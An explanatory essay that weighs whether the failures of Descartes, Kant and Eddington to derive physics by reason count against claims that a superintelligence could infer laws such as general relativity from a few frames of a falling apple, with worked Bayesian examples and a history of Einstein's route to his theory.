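# Whether the historical failures of a priori physics count against superintelligent inference from sparse data

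## What is claimed about a superintelligence and a falling apple, and what is the objection from history?

A priori physics is the attempt to establish laws of nature mainly by reasoning from principles held to be certain, with little use of observation. René Descartes tried it in the seventeenth century and the astronomer Arthur Eddington in the twentieth, and most of what they and others derived this way turned out to be wrong. Some writers expect a superintelligence, a machine that far outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, to work out deep laws of physics from a handful of observations. Critics doubt it, and the long run of failed derivations seems to support them. Defenders reply that, unlike Descartes, such a machine would compare a vast number of hypotheses with the data and treat none of them as certain.

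The best-known version of the claim comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who founded the web forum LessWrong. He wrote that three frames of video showing an apple fall would be enough for a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam to come up with general relativity as a hypothesis. (A Bayesian machine revises its probabilities by a rule explained below.) He added that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time and falling bodies follow the curvature. Newton's older theory treats gravity as a force between masses, and the two theories predict almost exactly the same motion for an apple.

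### From picture grids to a physics

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The timing lines up only for an observer on Earth. People read the changes as ones and zeros and start looking for structure.

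They find a good deal of it within hours. Successive blocks of 32 bits differ in only a few places, so the message is highly redundant, and from the 16,385th bit onward it approximately repeats itself. Since 16,384 is 512 times 32, this suggests a grid with rows of 512 cells, each holding four 8-bit numbers. Cells resemble their sideways neighbours more than the cells below them. This counts against everyone's first guess, a flat picture in four colours, because the two resemblances should then be about equal. The stars stop after 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half, with 256 rows complete.

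After years of work, two theories remain. One group thinks the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three dimensions behave differently from the other two. The other group thinks it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule. To guard against theories that only fit the data everyone has already seen, the scientists show gifted students just the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the other 224.

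A second grid arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next state of any of the leading automata. Physicists now guess at laws of motion. After another ten years, the third grid gives them information about accelerations, and they have to make major revisions to those laws. The fourth adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look much as the physicists expect. The apple video follows the same pattern, since one frame gives a position, two give a velocity, and three give an acceleration.

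Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. The story cannot be evidence for that, since its author decided what the grids contain, but it does offer an argument about where hypotheses come from. Mathematicians can invent the ingredients of a physical theory before anyone has a use for them, as Bernhard Riemann did with the curved geometries that Einstein later needed. Yudkowsky also holds that the physics of our universe is "not that complicated in an absolute sense", so a search through simple theories ought to reach it. Neither point implies that three pictures would prove anything. The physicists in the story also have a decade to study each grid, and each grid contains millions of bits. Even so, their equations after the second grid are still too incomplete to describe a whole universe.

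### Written down, considered or believed

The sentence about the apple can mean at least three things. On the weakest reading, the machine includes general relativity somewhere in a list of hypotheses. A program that printed every mathematical formula in order of length would eventually do this without a camera, so observing the apple would be unnecessary. On a stronger reading, the machine seriously considers the theory, giving it enough probability to make it worth working out the consequences and looking for a test. On the strongest reading, the machine believes the theory, which means it finds the theory more probable than all its rivals combined.

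Yudkowsky's wording fits the claim that a superintelligence would seriously consider general relativity. He says the theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but still "under direct consideration". His critics have tended to answer the stronger claim that the machine would believe it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, quotes the sentence with an ellipsis in place of the comparison with Newton, then objects that three frames are far too few to tell a reasoner which of infinitely many possible universes it inhabits. This is a good objection to the claim about belief. To rule out serious consideration, one would also have to show that so many similarly simple theories fit the frames that the machine would have no reason to give general relativity particular attention. The pseudonymous computational physicist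 titotal has also published a detailed rebuttal of the apple passage.

I think most physicists would grant that this further step is plausible, but it is a claim about how many rivals there are and how simple they are.

 That is a matter for calculation, and the history of physics does not settle it either way.

### The argument from history

Put as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs like this:

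1. From Descartes to Eddington, very able thinkers tried to establish laws of physics mainly by reasoning, with little use of observation.
2. Most of the laws they arrived at were wrong, and it took observation and experiment to correct them.
3. The best explanation is that reasoning cannot pin down the laws of nature when observations are few, however able the reasoner.
4. A superintelligence that inferred deep physics from a few observations would have to lean on reasoning in the same way.
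5. So we should not expect a superintelligence to infer deep physics from a few observations.

Historians can check the first two premises. Most of the disagreement is about the third and fourth. The third is only one possible explanation of the historical record, and the fourth compares a seventeenth-century philosopher to a machine that nobody has built. The conclusion is modest, since it is about what to expect and does not settle what is possible.

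Critics imply this argument more often than they state it, though the broader claim behind it, that intelligence makes no progress without experiment, is easy to find. In *Thinkism* (2008), published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, criticises the idea that one only has to think about problems smartly enough to solve them, which he calls "thinkism". His main examples are cancer and ageing, where experiments on living things take months or years however fast the experimenter thinks. He also says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly does not appeal to Descartes or Eddington. His case is strongest where the relevant data do not exist yet, and weaker on the question the apple raises of how much a better reasoner could infer from data already available.

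Other critics start from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that people learn what causes what from experience and never by examining their ideas. They argue that if Hume was right, the need for experiments and good datasets will limit even a very advanced AI. They also use Hume to make a separate complaint about human forecasters, whose predictions about superintelligence are long chains of reasoning with few observations behind them. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accuses Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares of offering "a daisy chain of thought experiments". That criticism could be fair without telling us anything about what a machine could infer from a video.

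Some of the doubters expect a great deal from AI. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin says that the industry will eventually create minds as intelligent as ours in every sense, but she maintains that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. She is willing to bet that no version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, will replace laboratory experiments in biotechnology. Researchers at the institute Forethought take a middle position in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, arguing that data shortages will slow the rapid improvement of AI by AI but not stop it.

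A different objection comes from chaos, the extreme sensitivity of some systems to tiny differences in their starting state. Internet of Bugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, argues that no machine could predict how humanity would respond to an attack, for the same reason that nobody can forecast the weather months ahead. Even if this is right, it doesn't count against the claim about the apple, which is about inferring physical laws. Meteorologists know the laws that govern air very well and still cannot say whether it will rain in three months. Chaos limits forecasts of particular events, even in systems with very simple laws.

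Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of Kelly's point. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster. Similarly, even brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for results. But they add that thought can partly replace experiment: a better reasoner may notice that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or run many tests at once and separate the results afterwards. Their example is Einstein, who they think is impressive above all for how little data he needed. Both sides therefore accept that a superintelligence would need some data, but they disagree about how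 much and about how far thought can replace the rest.

### Two meanings of "rationalist"

The objection is appealing partly because the word "rationalist" has two uses. Philosophical rationalism is the view that reason alone can yield substantial knowledge of the world, and Descartes is its most famous defender. The people around LessWrong also call themselves rationalists, which makes it easy to see them as his intellectual successors and count his failures against them.

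Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent blogger in that community, answered a critic who had reasoned much like this. She rejected rationalism because she was an empiricist, someone who rests knowledge on observation. In Slate Star Codex's *Why I Am Not Rene Descartes*, he replied that the two rationalisms "share a name, nothing more". Descartes's kind concerns concepts that people know before experience, such as the truth that one and one must always make two. A founding text of the modern kind, the *Twelve Virtues of Rationality*, lists empiricism among its virtues and warns that nobody can draw a true map of a city by sitting in a bedroom with closed eyes. Alexander added that Descartes was a keen experimenter who cut open living dogs to feel how the heart contracts. Since Descartes did look at nature, the first premise above has to concern how he tried to justify his laws.

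The reply answers the argument from the name. It is weaker against the argument from history, which anyone can restate without the word "rationalist", and it leaves standing the fourth premise, that inference from very few observations must rely on reasoning as heavily as Descartes did. Alexander rather invites that comparison in his closing lines. After defending empiricism at length, he ranks reasoners by how much they can do with how little evidence, and puts this at the top: "A superintelligence can take a grain of sand and envision the entire universe." Einstein comes next, with a few basic facts about light and gravity. The line about the grain of sand is a flourish, and Alexander gives no argument for it. Taken literally, it is a far stronger claim than Yudkowsky's about the apple.

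### Deduction, induction and bits of evidence

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what kind of reasoning the machine would do. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true, but a false premise can ruin everything that follows from it. Induction goes from observations to a hypothesis they support but do not guarantee. Bayes' rule is the standard way to quantify that support.

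Suppose that an astronomer photographs a faint point of light and wonders whether it is a planet or a star. From similar cases she gives "planet" a probability of 20 per cent and "star" 80 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4. These are her priors, the probabilities she assigns before counting the new evidence. The next night she takes a second photograph, and the point seems to have moved. If it is a planet, she has an 80 per cent chance of seeing such a shift. If it is a star, blur in the picture has a 10 per cent chance of imitating one. The shift is therefore eight times more probable if the point is a planet, and that ratio is the Bayes factor. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

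new odds = prior odds × Bayes factor = 1/4 × 8 = 2

The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of a planet, a probability of about 67 per cent. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a factor of eight is three bits. If a third photograph with independent blur shows a further shift that is equally strong evidence, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent.

Suppose she adds a third hypothesis, that the point is an asteroid, and an asteroid would produce these shifts just as often as a planet. The Bayes factor between planet and asteroid is then 1, or zero bits. A thousand more photographs of the same kind would nearly eliminate the star but leave the odds between planet and asteroid exactly where her priors put them. To separate the two, she needs a different kind of observation, such as a view through a telescope powerful enough to show a planet's disc. A falling apple likewise barely distinguishes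 Newton's theory from Einstein's, so Yudkowsky's remark about Newtonian mechanics is a substantive concession.

A video can take up millions of bits of storage without containing a single bit of evidence that favours one theory over another. Yudkowsky acknowledges limits of this kind in *That Alien Message*. A reasoner should not expect one additional bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit with no correlation to a quantity provides no information about it. At best, then, ten bits could single out one of 1,024 equally probable hypotheses. He complains that people hear "there is a limit" and assume that it lies close to what human scientists achieve. His standard is Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. He would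 even bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to fully efficient use of its senses.

### Three causes of failure

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* distinguishes between what follows from a body of data in principle and what anyone could actually compute from it. If a man says that he has three siblings, and that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence could work out the sex of the third from that statement, because it doesn't contain the information. A map of two hundred cities does fully determine the shortest route through all of them, but a computer that tried every route in turn would not finish within the lifetime of the universe. Cleverer algorithms solve many maps of that size exactly, so what looks like a lack of computing power is sometimes the lack of a better method.

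A failed attempt to derive a law of physics can therefore have three causes. The first is poor method, when the thinker handled the available evidence badly, for instance by giving a false principle a probability of 100 per cent, which no later observation can lower under Bayes' rule. The second is limited computation, when the evidence and method were good enough but the search or calculation was too long for a human life. The third is underdetermination, when the available data fit two or more incompatible theories. Underdetermination is temporary if further data could distinguish between the theories, as with the planet and the asteroid, and permanent if no data ever could.

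These causes differ in how strongly they count against a superintelligence. A failure of method is only weak evidence against a machine that reasons by a better method. A failure of computation counts against the machine only if the calculation would also be too long for it. Underdetermination applies fully to a superintelligence, because a faster and more careful reasoner with the same data would still face all the theories that fit the data. The third premise of the historical argument treats every failure in the record as a case of underdetermination, which can be checked only by examining the individual cases.

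## What did the attempts to derive physics from reason do, and how did each fail?

The historical argument relies mainly on three cases: Descartes on collisions, Kant on mechanics and geometry, and Eddington on the constants of nature. Descartes believed he had found a source of certainty in the nature of God, Kant in the conditions of human experience, and Eddington in the way physicists make measurements.

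### Descartes and the colliding bodies

Descartes, in *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), began from the premise that God's perfection includes never changing the way he acts. God gave the world a certain amount of motion when he created it, so he must preserve exactly that amount. Descartes measured a body's motion as its size times its speed, regardless of direction. By this measure, a ball that bounces straight back off a wall at the same speed has as much motion as before.

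Descartes drew three laws from God's constancy. The first is that a body left to itself stays in the same state, whether resting or moving. The second is that a moving body tends to continue in a straight line. The third is that a body that runs into a stronger one changes direction but keeps all its motion, while a body that runs into a weaker one carries it along and loses as much motion as it gives. To apply the third law, he imagined two perfectly hard bodies on a single line with nothing else touching them, and stated seven rules for what happens when they meet. After the last rule he wrote, "These matters don't need proof because they are self-evident."

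Descartes's fourth rule of collision covers a moving body that strikes a slightly larger one at rest. He reasoned that the larger body always has more force to resist than the smaller has to push, no matter how fast the smaller one moves. The larger body therefore stays still, and the smaller one rebounds at its original speed. In a 1645 letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Physics*, he further argued that when bodies with incompatible states of motion collide, the change is always the smallest that makes those states compatible, and that reversing the small body takes less change than making it push the large one.

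Suppose the moving body has a mass of 1 and a speed of 3, and the resting body has a mass of 2. (Descartes had no modern concept of mass, which stands in here for his "size".) In an elastic collision, where no energy goes into heat or dents, the outcome is quite different from his:

| | Small body | Large body | Total of size × speed | Total with direction counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the collision | 3 forwards | at rest | 3 | 3 |
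| Afterwards, by rule four | 3 backwards | at rest | 3 | −3 |
| Afterwards, if elastic | 1 backwards | 2 forwards | 5 | 3 |

Descartes kept his own total constant, but the elastic collision raises that total from 3 to 5. The collision conserves what physicists now call momentum, which counts backward motion as negative. Rule four changes the momentum from 3 to −3.

Descartes did use observations. A javelin keeps flying after it leaves the hand, a stone released from a sling flies off in a straight line, and a hard projectile bounces off a hard body but stops in a soft one. These observations are good evidence for parts of his laws, especially the first two, which Newton later combined into his own first law. But they don't test rule four, which anyone could have tested by rolling a small ball into a larger one.

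Descartes knew that experience often seemed to conflict with his rules of collision, and he thought the reason was obvious. The rules describe perfectly hard and completely isolated bodies, and no bodies near us are like that, because air and other fluids press on them from every side. Under his fifth rule, a larger moving body always pushes a smaller resting one along. Since he also thought that only rest holds the parts of a solid together, this implied that a hand should easily snap an iron nail in two. He answered that a hand is too soft to push on the nail as a single body. In the French edition of 1647, he added that we should trust reason over our senses here, even if experience seemed to show the opposite.

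Physicists normally ignore the air, as Galileo did with falling bodies. But the harder the balls and the thinner the air, the closer collisions come to the elastic result. If air and softness were hiding the truth of Descartes's rule four, collisions would instead come closer to what he predicted.

His rules also conflict with one another, which a reader could discover without any experiment. A passenger on a boat moving at speed 3 alongside the small body in the example would see that body at rest and the large one approaching it at speed 3. Rule five then applies, so the two bodies should move off together at speed 2, which is Descartes's total of 2 × 3 = 6 divided by their combined size of 3. But if rule four is correct for someone on the shore, the passenger should see the large body continue at 3 and the small one move ahead of it at 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points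 out that the two rules describe the same relative motion. Descartes could reply that only one of the bodies is really at rest, but he defined motion as a change of immediate neighbours, and that definition does not even determine whether two bodies are approaching each other.

The predicted outcome also changes abruptly with a small change in size. If the resting body is very slightly larger than the moving one, the moving body bounces back at full speed, but if it is very slightly smaller, the moving body continues at about half speed and takes the other with it. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, later objected that such a small difference in the cause should not produce such a large difference in the effect.

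Christiaan Huygens, a Dutch physicist whose father knew Descartes and who had studied Descartes's work closely in his youth, corrected the rules. Most of the correct theory was already in his notes from 1652 and a manuscript of 1656, according to van Holten (2025) in *On Huygens’ derivation of the laws of elastic collisions*, but he was slow to publish. In a 1665 letter quoted in *De Zeventiende Eeuw. Jaargang 12*, the philosopher Spinoza complained that Huygens had long boasted that Descartes's laws were "almost all false" but had not given a single example. The Royal Society in London heard Huygens's paper, *De motu corporum ex mutuo impulsu*, on 7 January 1669, and summaries appeared in print that year.

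Huygens started from inertia, from the rule that two equal bodies meeting at equal speeds bounce back at those speeds, and from the principle that a steady motion shared by everything makes no difference to a collision. He pictured a man on a smoothly moving boat knocking two balls together, an example that the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* explains using the engraving in his book. The man and a spectator on the bank see the same balls collide at different speeds, so a law that holds for one must hold for the other.

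For bodies of unequal mass, there is always some boat speed at which a passenger sees both bodies reverse direction and keep their speeds. In the example, the boat moves forwards at speed 1. The passenger sees the small body approach at 2 forwards and the large one at 1 backwards. After the collision, the passenger sees the small body move backwards at 2 and the large one forwards at 1. Adding the boat's forward speed of 1 gives the motion seen by the spectator on the bank, with the small body moving backwards at 1 and the large one forwards at 2.

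To show that the total of mass times the square of speed stays the same, Huygens imagined the bodies gaining their speeds by falling from a height and climbing again after the collision. He used Galileo's law of fall and the principle that the bodies' common centre of gravity cannot end up higher than it started. In the example, this total also stays the same, at 9 before and after the collision. Van Holten shows that the constancy of this total and the reversal of relative speed together imply that momentum stays constant.

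Huygens corrected Descartes on collisions largely by reasoning. But his principles came from experience with falling and moving bodies, and he correctly predicted the speeds of balls in collision experiments at the Royal Society. Descartes's failure is hard to blame on a shortage of data, since anyone with two balls and a smooth table could have made the relevant observation.

### Kant and the conditions of experience

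The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant accepted Hume's point that observation can show what happens but never what must happen. In *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786), he also held that a science in the full sense needs laws we know to be necessary. He called the chemistry of his day a systematic art rather than a full science because it rested on observed regularities.

Kant's solution was that some laws hold for everything we can experience because our minds organise experience according to them. We can therefore know these laws a priori, without relying on any particular observation. He had already applied this idea to geometry in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), where he argued that space is the form in which we perceive things outside us and that geometry describes that form. He took geometry to be Euclid's, in which the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees.

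Kant gave proofs of three laws of mechanics. He argued that the total amount of matter never changes, because matter consists of substances, and substances neither begin nor cease to exist. He also argued that a body keeps its speed and direction unless something outside it causes a change, because every change has a cause and lifeless matter has no inner causes such as desires. The third law was that action equals reaction in every transfer of motion.

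Kant's proof of the last law deals with the kind of collision Descartes got wrong. When a moving body approaches a resting one, the distance between them shrinks for both equally, so Kant saw no reason to attribute all the motion to one of them. He divided the speed between them in inverse proportion to their masses. With the same numbers as before, the small body gets a speed of 2 and the large body a speed of 1 in the opposite direction, so their amounts of motion, 1 × 2 and 2 × 1, are equal and cancel on impact. To a spectator who saw the large body at rest before the impact, the two bodies move together at speed 1 afterwards.

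That is the correct answer for bodies that do not bounce, the case Kant was describing. He inferred that any body, however large, must move when any other body, however small or slow, hits it. Descartes had deduced that a small body can never move a larger one at rest. Both claimed certainty, but they reached opposite conclusions about the same event.

Kant said that the concept of matter is empirical, though he believed he could analyse it without using any particular observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Philosophy of Science* notes that he rejected the principle of inertia in 1746 but gave inertia an important role in a work of 1756, as part of a turn towards Newtonian principles. By 1786, 99 years after Newton published his laws of motion, Kant was presenting a law of inertia as essential to natural science. The encyclopedia adds that both Newton's physics and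 the tradition of Leibniz shaped Kant's laws. Still, it is difficult to believe that reason alone led him to principles that he had once rejected and that physicists around him were using with great success.

Physicists of the twentieth century overturned four of Kant's claims as he had stated them:

- **Euclidean space.** Euclid's geometry holds only approximately in the curved space of general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Astronomers at the solar eclipse of 1919 found that starlight passing the Sun bends about twice as much as a Newtonian calculation gives. In Einstein's theory the curvature of space accounts for half of the bending. Whether anyone could have detected such an effect in Kant's day is another matter.
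- **The addition of speeds.** Kant argued a priori that motions combine by simple addition. Under special relativity (1905), a probe that leaves a ship at half the speed of light, when the ship itself is doing half the speed of light, travels at only four-fifths of that speed.
- **Instant attraction.** Kant argued that matter attracts other matter immediately through empty space. Changes in gravity in fact travel at the speed of light. In 2017 astronomers detected gravitational waves and gamma rays from the same pair of colliding stars, and the two signals arrived within two seconds of each other after a journey of about 130 million years.
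- **The permanence of matter.** An electron and its antiparticle, the positron, can destroy each other and leave only light.

Quantum mechanics also casts doubt on Kant's premise that every change has a cause. The standard theory gives only a probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next minute, although in some interpretations a hidden cause determines when it decays.

Kant's laws of mechanics survive in revised forms. A body free of forces follows the straightest possible path through curved spacetime. Action and reaction balance once physicists include the momentum that fields carry. Mass counts as a form of energy, and the conserved quantity is energy.

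Philosophers have also revised Kant's idea of the a priori. Hans Reichenbach argued in 1920 that Kant had conflated two claims about certain principles, that they are necessarily true forever and that they make knowledge of an object possible. Reichenbach rejected the first claim and kept the second. Michael Friedman, an influential modern interpreter of Kant, holds a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reads Kant's laws as defining what it is for a body truly to move, so a physicist needs them before she can measure any true motion. Friedman himself thinks that every physical theory needs some principles of this kind, but that the principles may change when the theory does. This is a serious position that still has defenders, but it gives up the certainty Kant was trying to secure.

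### Eddington and the number 137

Eddington helped to measure the bending of starlight at the 1919 eclipse, so he knew that observation could overturn an old theory. From 1929 until his death in 1944, he tried to calculate the basic numbers of physics without measuring them. His main target was the fine-structure constant, which gives the strength of the electric force between charged particles. Its units cancel, so its value is the same whether physicists use metres or feet. They usually quote its inverse, which is close to 137.

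Eddington explained his premise with a story in *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939). A man studies sea life using a net with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. He could have reached his law by examining the net. Eddington believed that the fundamental laws of physics likewise come from the methods physicists use, so studying those methods carefully would reveal the laws in advance.

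The calculation began with the equation for the electron that Paul Dirac had published in 1928. It uses square arrays of numbers, four by four, which have 16 independent elements. Eddington argued that the interaction of two electrons involves pairs of such elements, one for each electron. Since the electrons are alike, it should not matter which element belongs to which. The number of pairs is then

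16 × 17 / 2 = 136

The count is correct. Two sixteen-sided dice, for example, can show 136 different combinations if it doesn't matter which die shows which number. But the step from this count to the strength of a force lacked support.

In 1929 Eddington calculated that the inverse of the fine-structure constant was 136, when measurements put it a little above 137. He soon raised his result to 137 by counting one more element, which he connected with the possibility of two indistinguishable electrons changing places. He also calculated that the universe contains 136 × 2²⁵⁶ protons. His value for the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's was about 1,848, while the measured ratio is 1,836.

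Some readers, including Caldin, thought that the physics was brilliant and only the philosophy was wrong. In *Eddington, Physics and Philosophy*, his review of the 1939 book, Caldin accepted that the calculated values agreed with experiment but objected to the claim that they were a priori. Eddington's general remarks about measurement, for instance that it compares one length with another and so involves four physical things, produce no numbers until he brings in relativity and quantum theory. Physicists believe those theories because of a great many experiments, including those showing that the speed of light is the same for every observer.

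Caldin also found Eddington using "a priori" in three senses. One meant knowledge that comes before an observation but after physicists have planned how to observe, and that plan depends on earlier experiments. Eddington called his laws "compulsory, universal and exact", but elsewhere in the same book he allowed that observation could test them. Caldin proposed treating the work instead as an ordinary unifying theory, which becomes more probable whenever a deduction from it agrees with experiment.

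By that standard the theory failed as measurements improved from the 1940s on. The inverse fine-structure constant is about 137.036, which differs from 137 by more than a hundred thousand times the remaining uncertainty. Physicists also discovered that the effective strength of the electromagnetic force changes with energy. In collisions energetic enough to make a Z boson, a particle about as heavy as a hundred hydrogen atoms, the inverse is near 128, so there is no reason to expect a whole number at low energies. Eddington did not live to see most of this, and his last account, *Fundamental Theory*, was published posthumously in 1946. His theory deserves less credit than it seems to for matching early measurements closely, because he chose its final step when he already knew roughly what the answer should be.

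Edward Arthur Milne, a mathematician at Oxford, also tried in the 1930s to deduce laws of motion and gravitation from how observers exchange light signals, together with the principle that the universe looks the same to all suitably placed observers. In 1937 the astrophysicist Herbert Dingle attacked Eddington, Milne and Dirac in a *Nature* article called "Modern Aristotelianism". He accused them of deducing nature from principles they had invented instead of starting from observation. Dingle was therefore making a version of the historical argument while Eddington was still at work, although he was criticizing human physicists.

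### How much observation went into each case

Descartes, Kant and Eddington all used observations. Descartes cited slings and javelins, Kant already knew Newton's mechanics, and Eddington relied on relativity, quantum theory and a measured value. The first premise of the historical argument, that able thinkers tried to establish laws with little use of observation, is true of how the three claimed to justify their laws. In arriving at those laws, they used plenty of observations but gave them too little weight against their principles.

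| Case | Held certain | Observations used | Result | What refuted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descartes, 1644 | God never changes, so total size × speed stays constant | Javelins, slings, rebounding projectiles | Seven collision rules, of which only the first is right for elastic bodies | Huygens's theory (in notes by 1652, in print in 1669) and collision experiments |
| Kant, 1781 and 1786 | The mind imposes certain laws on all experience | The empirical concept of matter, and the success of Newton's physics | Euclidean space, simple addition of speeds, instant attraction, three laws of mechanics | Relativity (1905 and 1915), the eclipse of 1919 and later particle physics; the three laws survive in revised form |
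| Eddington, 1929 to 1946 | The methods of measurement fix the fundamental laws | Relativity, quantum theory and a measured value near 137 | An inverse fine-structure constant of 136, then 137 | Measurements from the 1940s onwards, now near 137.036 |

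## What does the record of failure and success show by itself?

General relativity is the defenders' main counterexample to failures like these. Einstein completed it in November 1915 without doing any experiments on gravity, and astronomers have since confirmed predictions about starlight, clocks and gravitational waves that nobody had tested at the time. If a human could develop such a theory mostly by thinking, the failures of Descartes, Kant and Eddington do not show that thinking cannot succeed when observations are few. How much the example helps the defenders depends on what Einstein had to work with.

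### Yudkowsky on Einstein

In his 2008 essay *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky pointed out that Einstein had almost no measurements that conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity. The exception was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which Yudkowsky believed Einstein had used only to check the finished theory. Einstein started instead from features that the other laws of physics share, which Yudkowsky calls the "character" of physical law. For example, these laws conserve energy and momentum, and under them a passenger in a closed room cannot tell whether the room is moving steadily or standing still. Einstein then looked for the simplest law of gravity with the same features.

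On this account, Einstein was reasoning from evidence. Suppose that only one in a thousand candidate laws of gravity conserves energy. A physicist who sees that every other known law conserves energy, and who is sure that gravity is no exception, can discard 99.9 per cent of the candidates before measuring anything about gravity, and so gains almost ten bits of information. Yudkowsky therefore describes Einstein's reasoning as "still induction". John Norton, a historian and philosopher of physics, had already classified the discovery similarly in *Eliminative Induction as a Method of Discovery* (1995). Eliminative induction means ruling out possibilities until only one or a few remain.

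Yudkowsky's earlier essay, *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), starts with a well-known story. Someone asked Einstein how he would have reacted if the 1919 eclipse measurements had contradicted his theory, and he answered that he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky thinks this confidence was reasonable and defends it with a calculation.

Suppose there are 100 million equally probable hypotheses, one of which is true. A test that a false hypothesis passes only one time in a million provides about 20 bits of evidence, but about 100 false hypotheses would still pass. Making the true hypothesis more probable than all its rivals combined takes about 27 bits, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. Yudkowsky argues that just singling out the right hypothesis as worth attention takes roughly the same amount, even if the person who does so calls it a hunch. Einstein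 did single out the right equations, so by this argument he must already have had the evidence.

Einstein is also unlikely to have had only just enough evidence. If singling out the theory took 29.3 bits and he had 29.5, the odds in its favour were 2^0.2, or about 1.15 to 1. Ten more bits would have made them more than 1,000 to 1. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a strange coincidence for the evidence to exceed the threshold by only a fraction of a bit, so Einstein probably had good reason to be almost certain.

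This last step does not hold for every discovery. When MinibearRex (2011) reopened discussion of the essay on LessWrong, JoshuaZ tested its argument on older cases. Kepler's elliptical orbits and Newton's law of gravity fit Yudkowsky's pattern, because each explained a mass of existing data as soon as someone tried it, but the chemistry of burning does not. One early theory held that a burning object gives off a substance called phlogiston, and another that it takes something from the air. Both explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar, and JoshuaZ thought that a good Bayesian in 1680 might well have preferred phlogiston. Chemists needed many careful weight measurements, including of gases, to settle the matter. The right hypothesis can thus deserve attention long before anyone has good reason to be sure of it.

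### What Einstein had to work with

The principles for which general relativity is famous helped Einstein less than he later suggested. *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (Norton, 2020) discusses three. The first is that all motion, including acceleration, is relative. The second, Mach's principle, is that a body's inertia comes from the other masses in the universe. The third, the principle of equivalence, is that steady acceleration in empty space has the same effects as a uniform gravitational field. Einstein eventually abandoned Mach's principle, which his finished theory did not satisfy. In 1912 the principle of equivalence led him to a theory that violated the conservation of momentum, and he weakened the principle to keep the conservation law.

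Norton thinks that more ordinary requirements did much of the work. The table lists the main ones, with the observations behind each.

| Requirement | Observations behind it | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| All bodies fall with the same acceleration | Experiments since Galileo, including Loránd Eötvös's, accurate to better than one part in ten million | Einstein's first attempts at a relativistic theory of gravity, in which a body's sideways speed changed how fast it fell |
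| Gravity must obey special relativity | A century of experiments on electricity, magnetism and light | Newton's instantaneous attraction |
| Energy and momentum are conserved | Mechanics, heat and electricity | Einstein's first field equation of 1912 |
| Newton's law holds approximately when gravity is weak and bodies move slowly | Two centuries of planetary astronomy | Any theory that gets ordinary orbits badly wrong |

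*Einstein's Physical Strategy, Energy Conservation, Symmetries, and Stability* (2016) notes that several leading historians now credit the discovery more to requirements of this kind than to the famous principles.

In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved that, in four-dimensional curved spacetime, only Einstein's equations can relate curvature to matter if the equations must keep the same form in all coordinates, respect conservation of energy and momentum, and involve no higher than second derivatives. These conditions leave open only the value of one adjustable constant. Most of the 27 bits, or whatever the true number is, therefore went into deciding that gravity is the curvature of spacetime.

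Einstein had little new data about gravity but an enormous amount of old data, which earlier physicists had condensed into a few laws. A machine that had read all the physics published by 1907 would be in a similar position, but one that had seen only three frames of a falling apple would have no planetary tables, no equations of electromagnetism and no results from Eötvös's balance. General relativity is therefore good evidence that an exceptional reasoner can get more out of existing knowledge than everyone else does, but weak evidence about what any reasoner could get out of three frames.

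### The wrong theory of 1913

Yudkowsky also claimed that Einstein did years of armchair reasoning "without making any mistakes that would have required further experimental evidence" to correct. Historians had already reconstructed Einstein's mistakes in detail by then.

In 1912 and early 1913, Einstein worked in Zürich with his former classmate, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. Janssen and Renn (2015) explain in *Arch and scaffold* that a surviving notebook from this period already contains the equations with which Einstein opened his final series of papers in November 1915. A *Book Review* (2008) of the history *The Genesis of General Relativity* adds that he had also written down, and rejected, the exact form that the final theory takes when gravity is weak. He gave up these equations because he wrongly thought they could not meet all his physical requirements.

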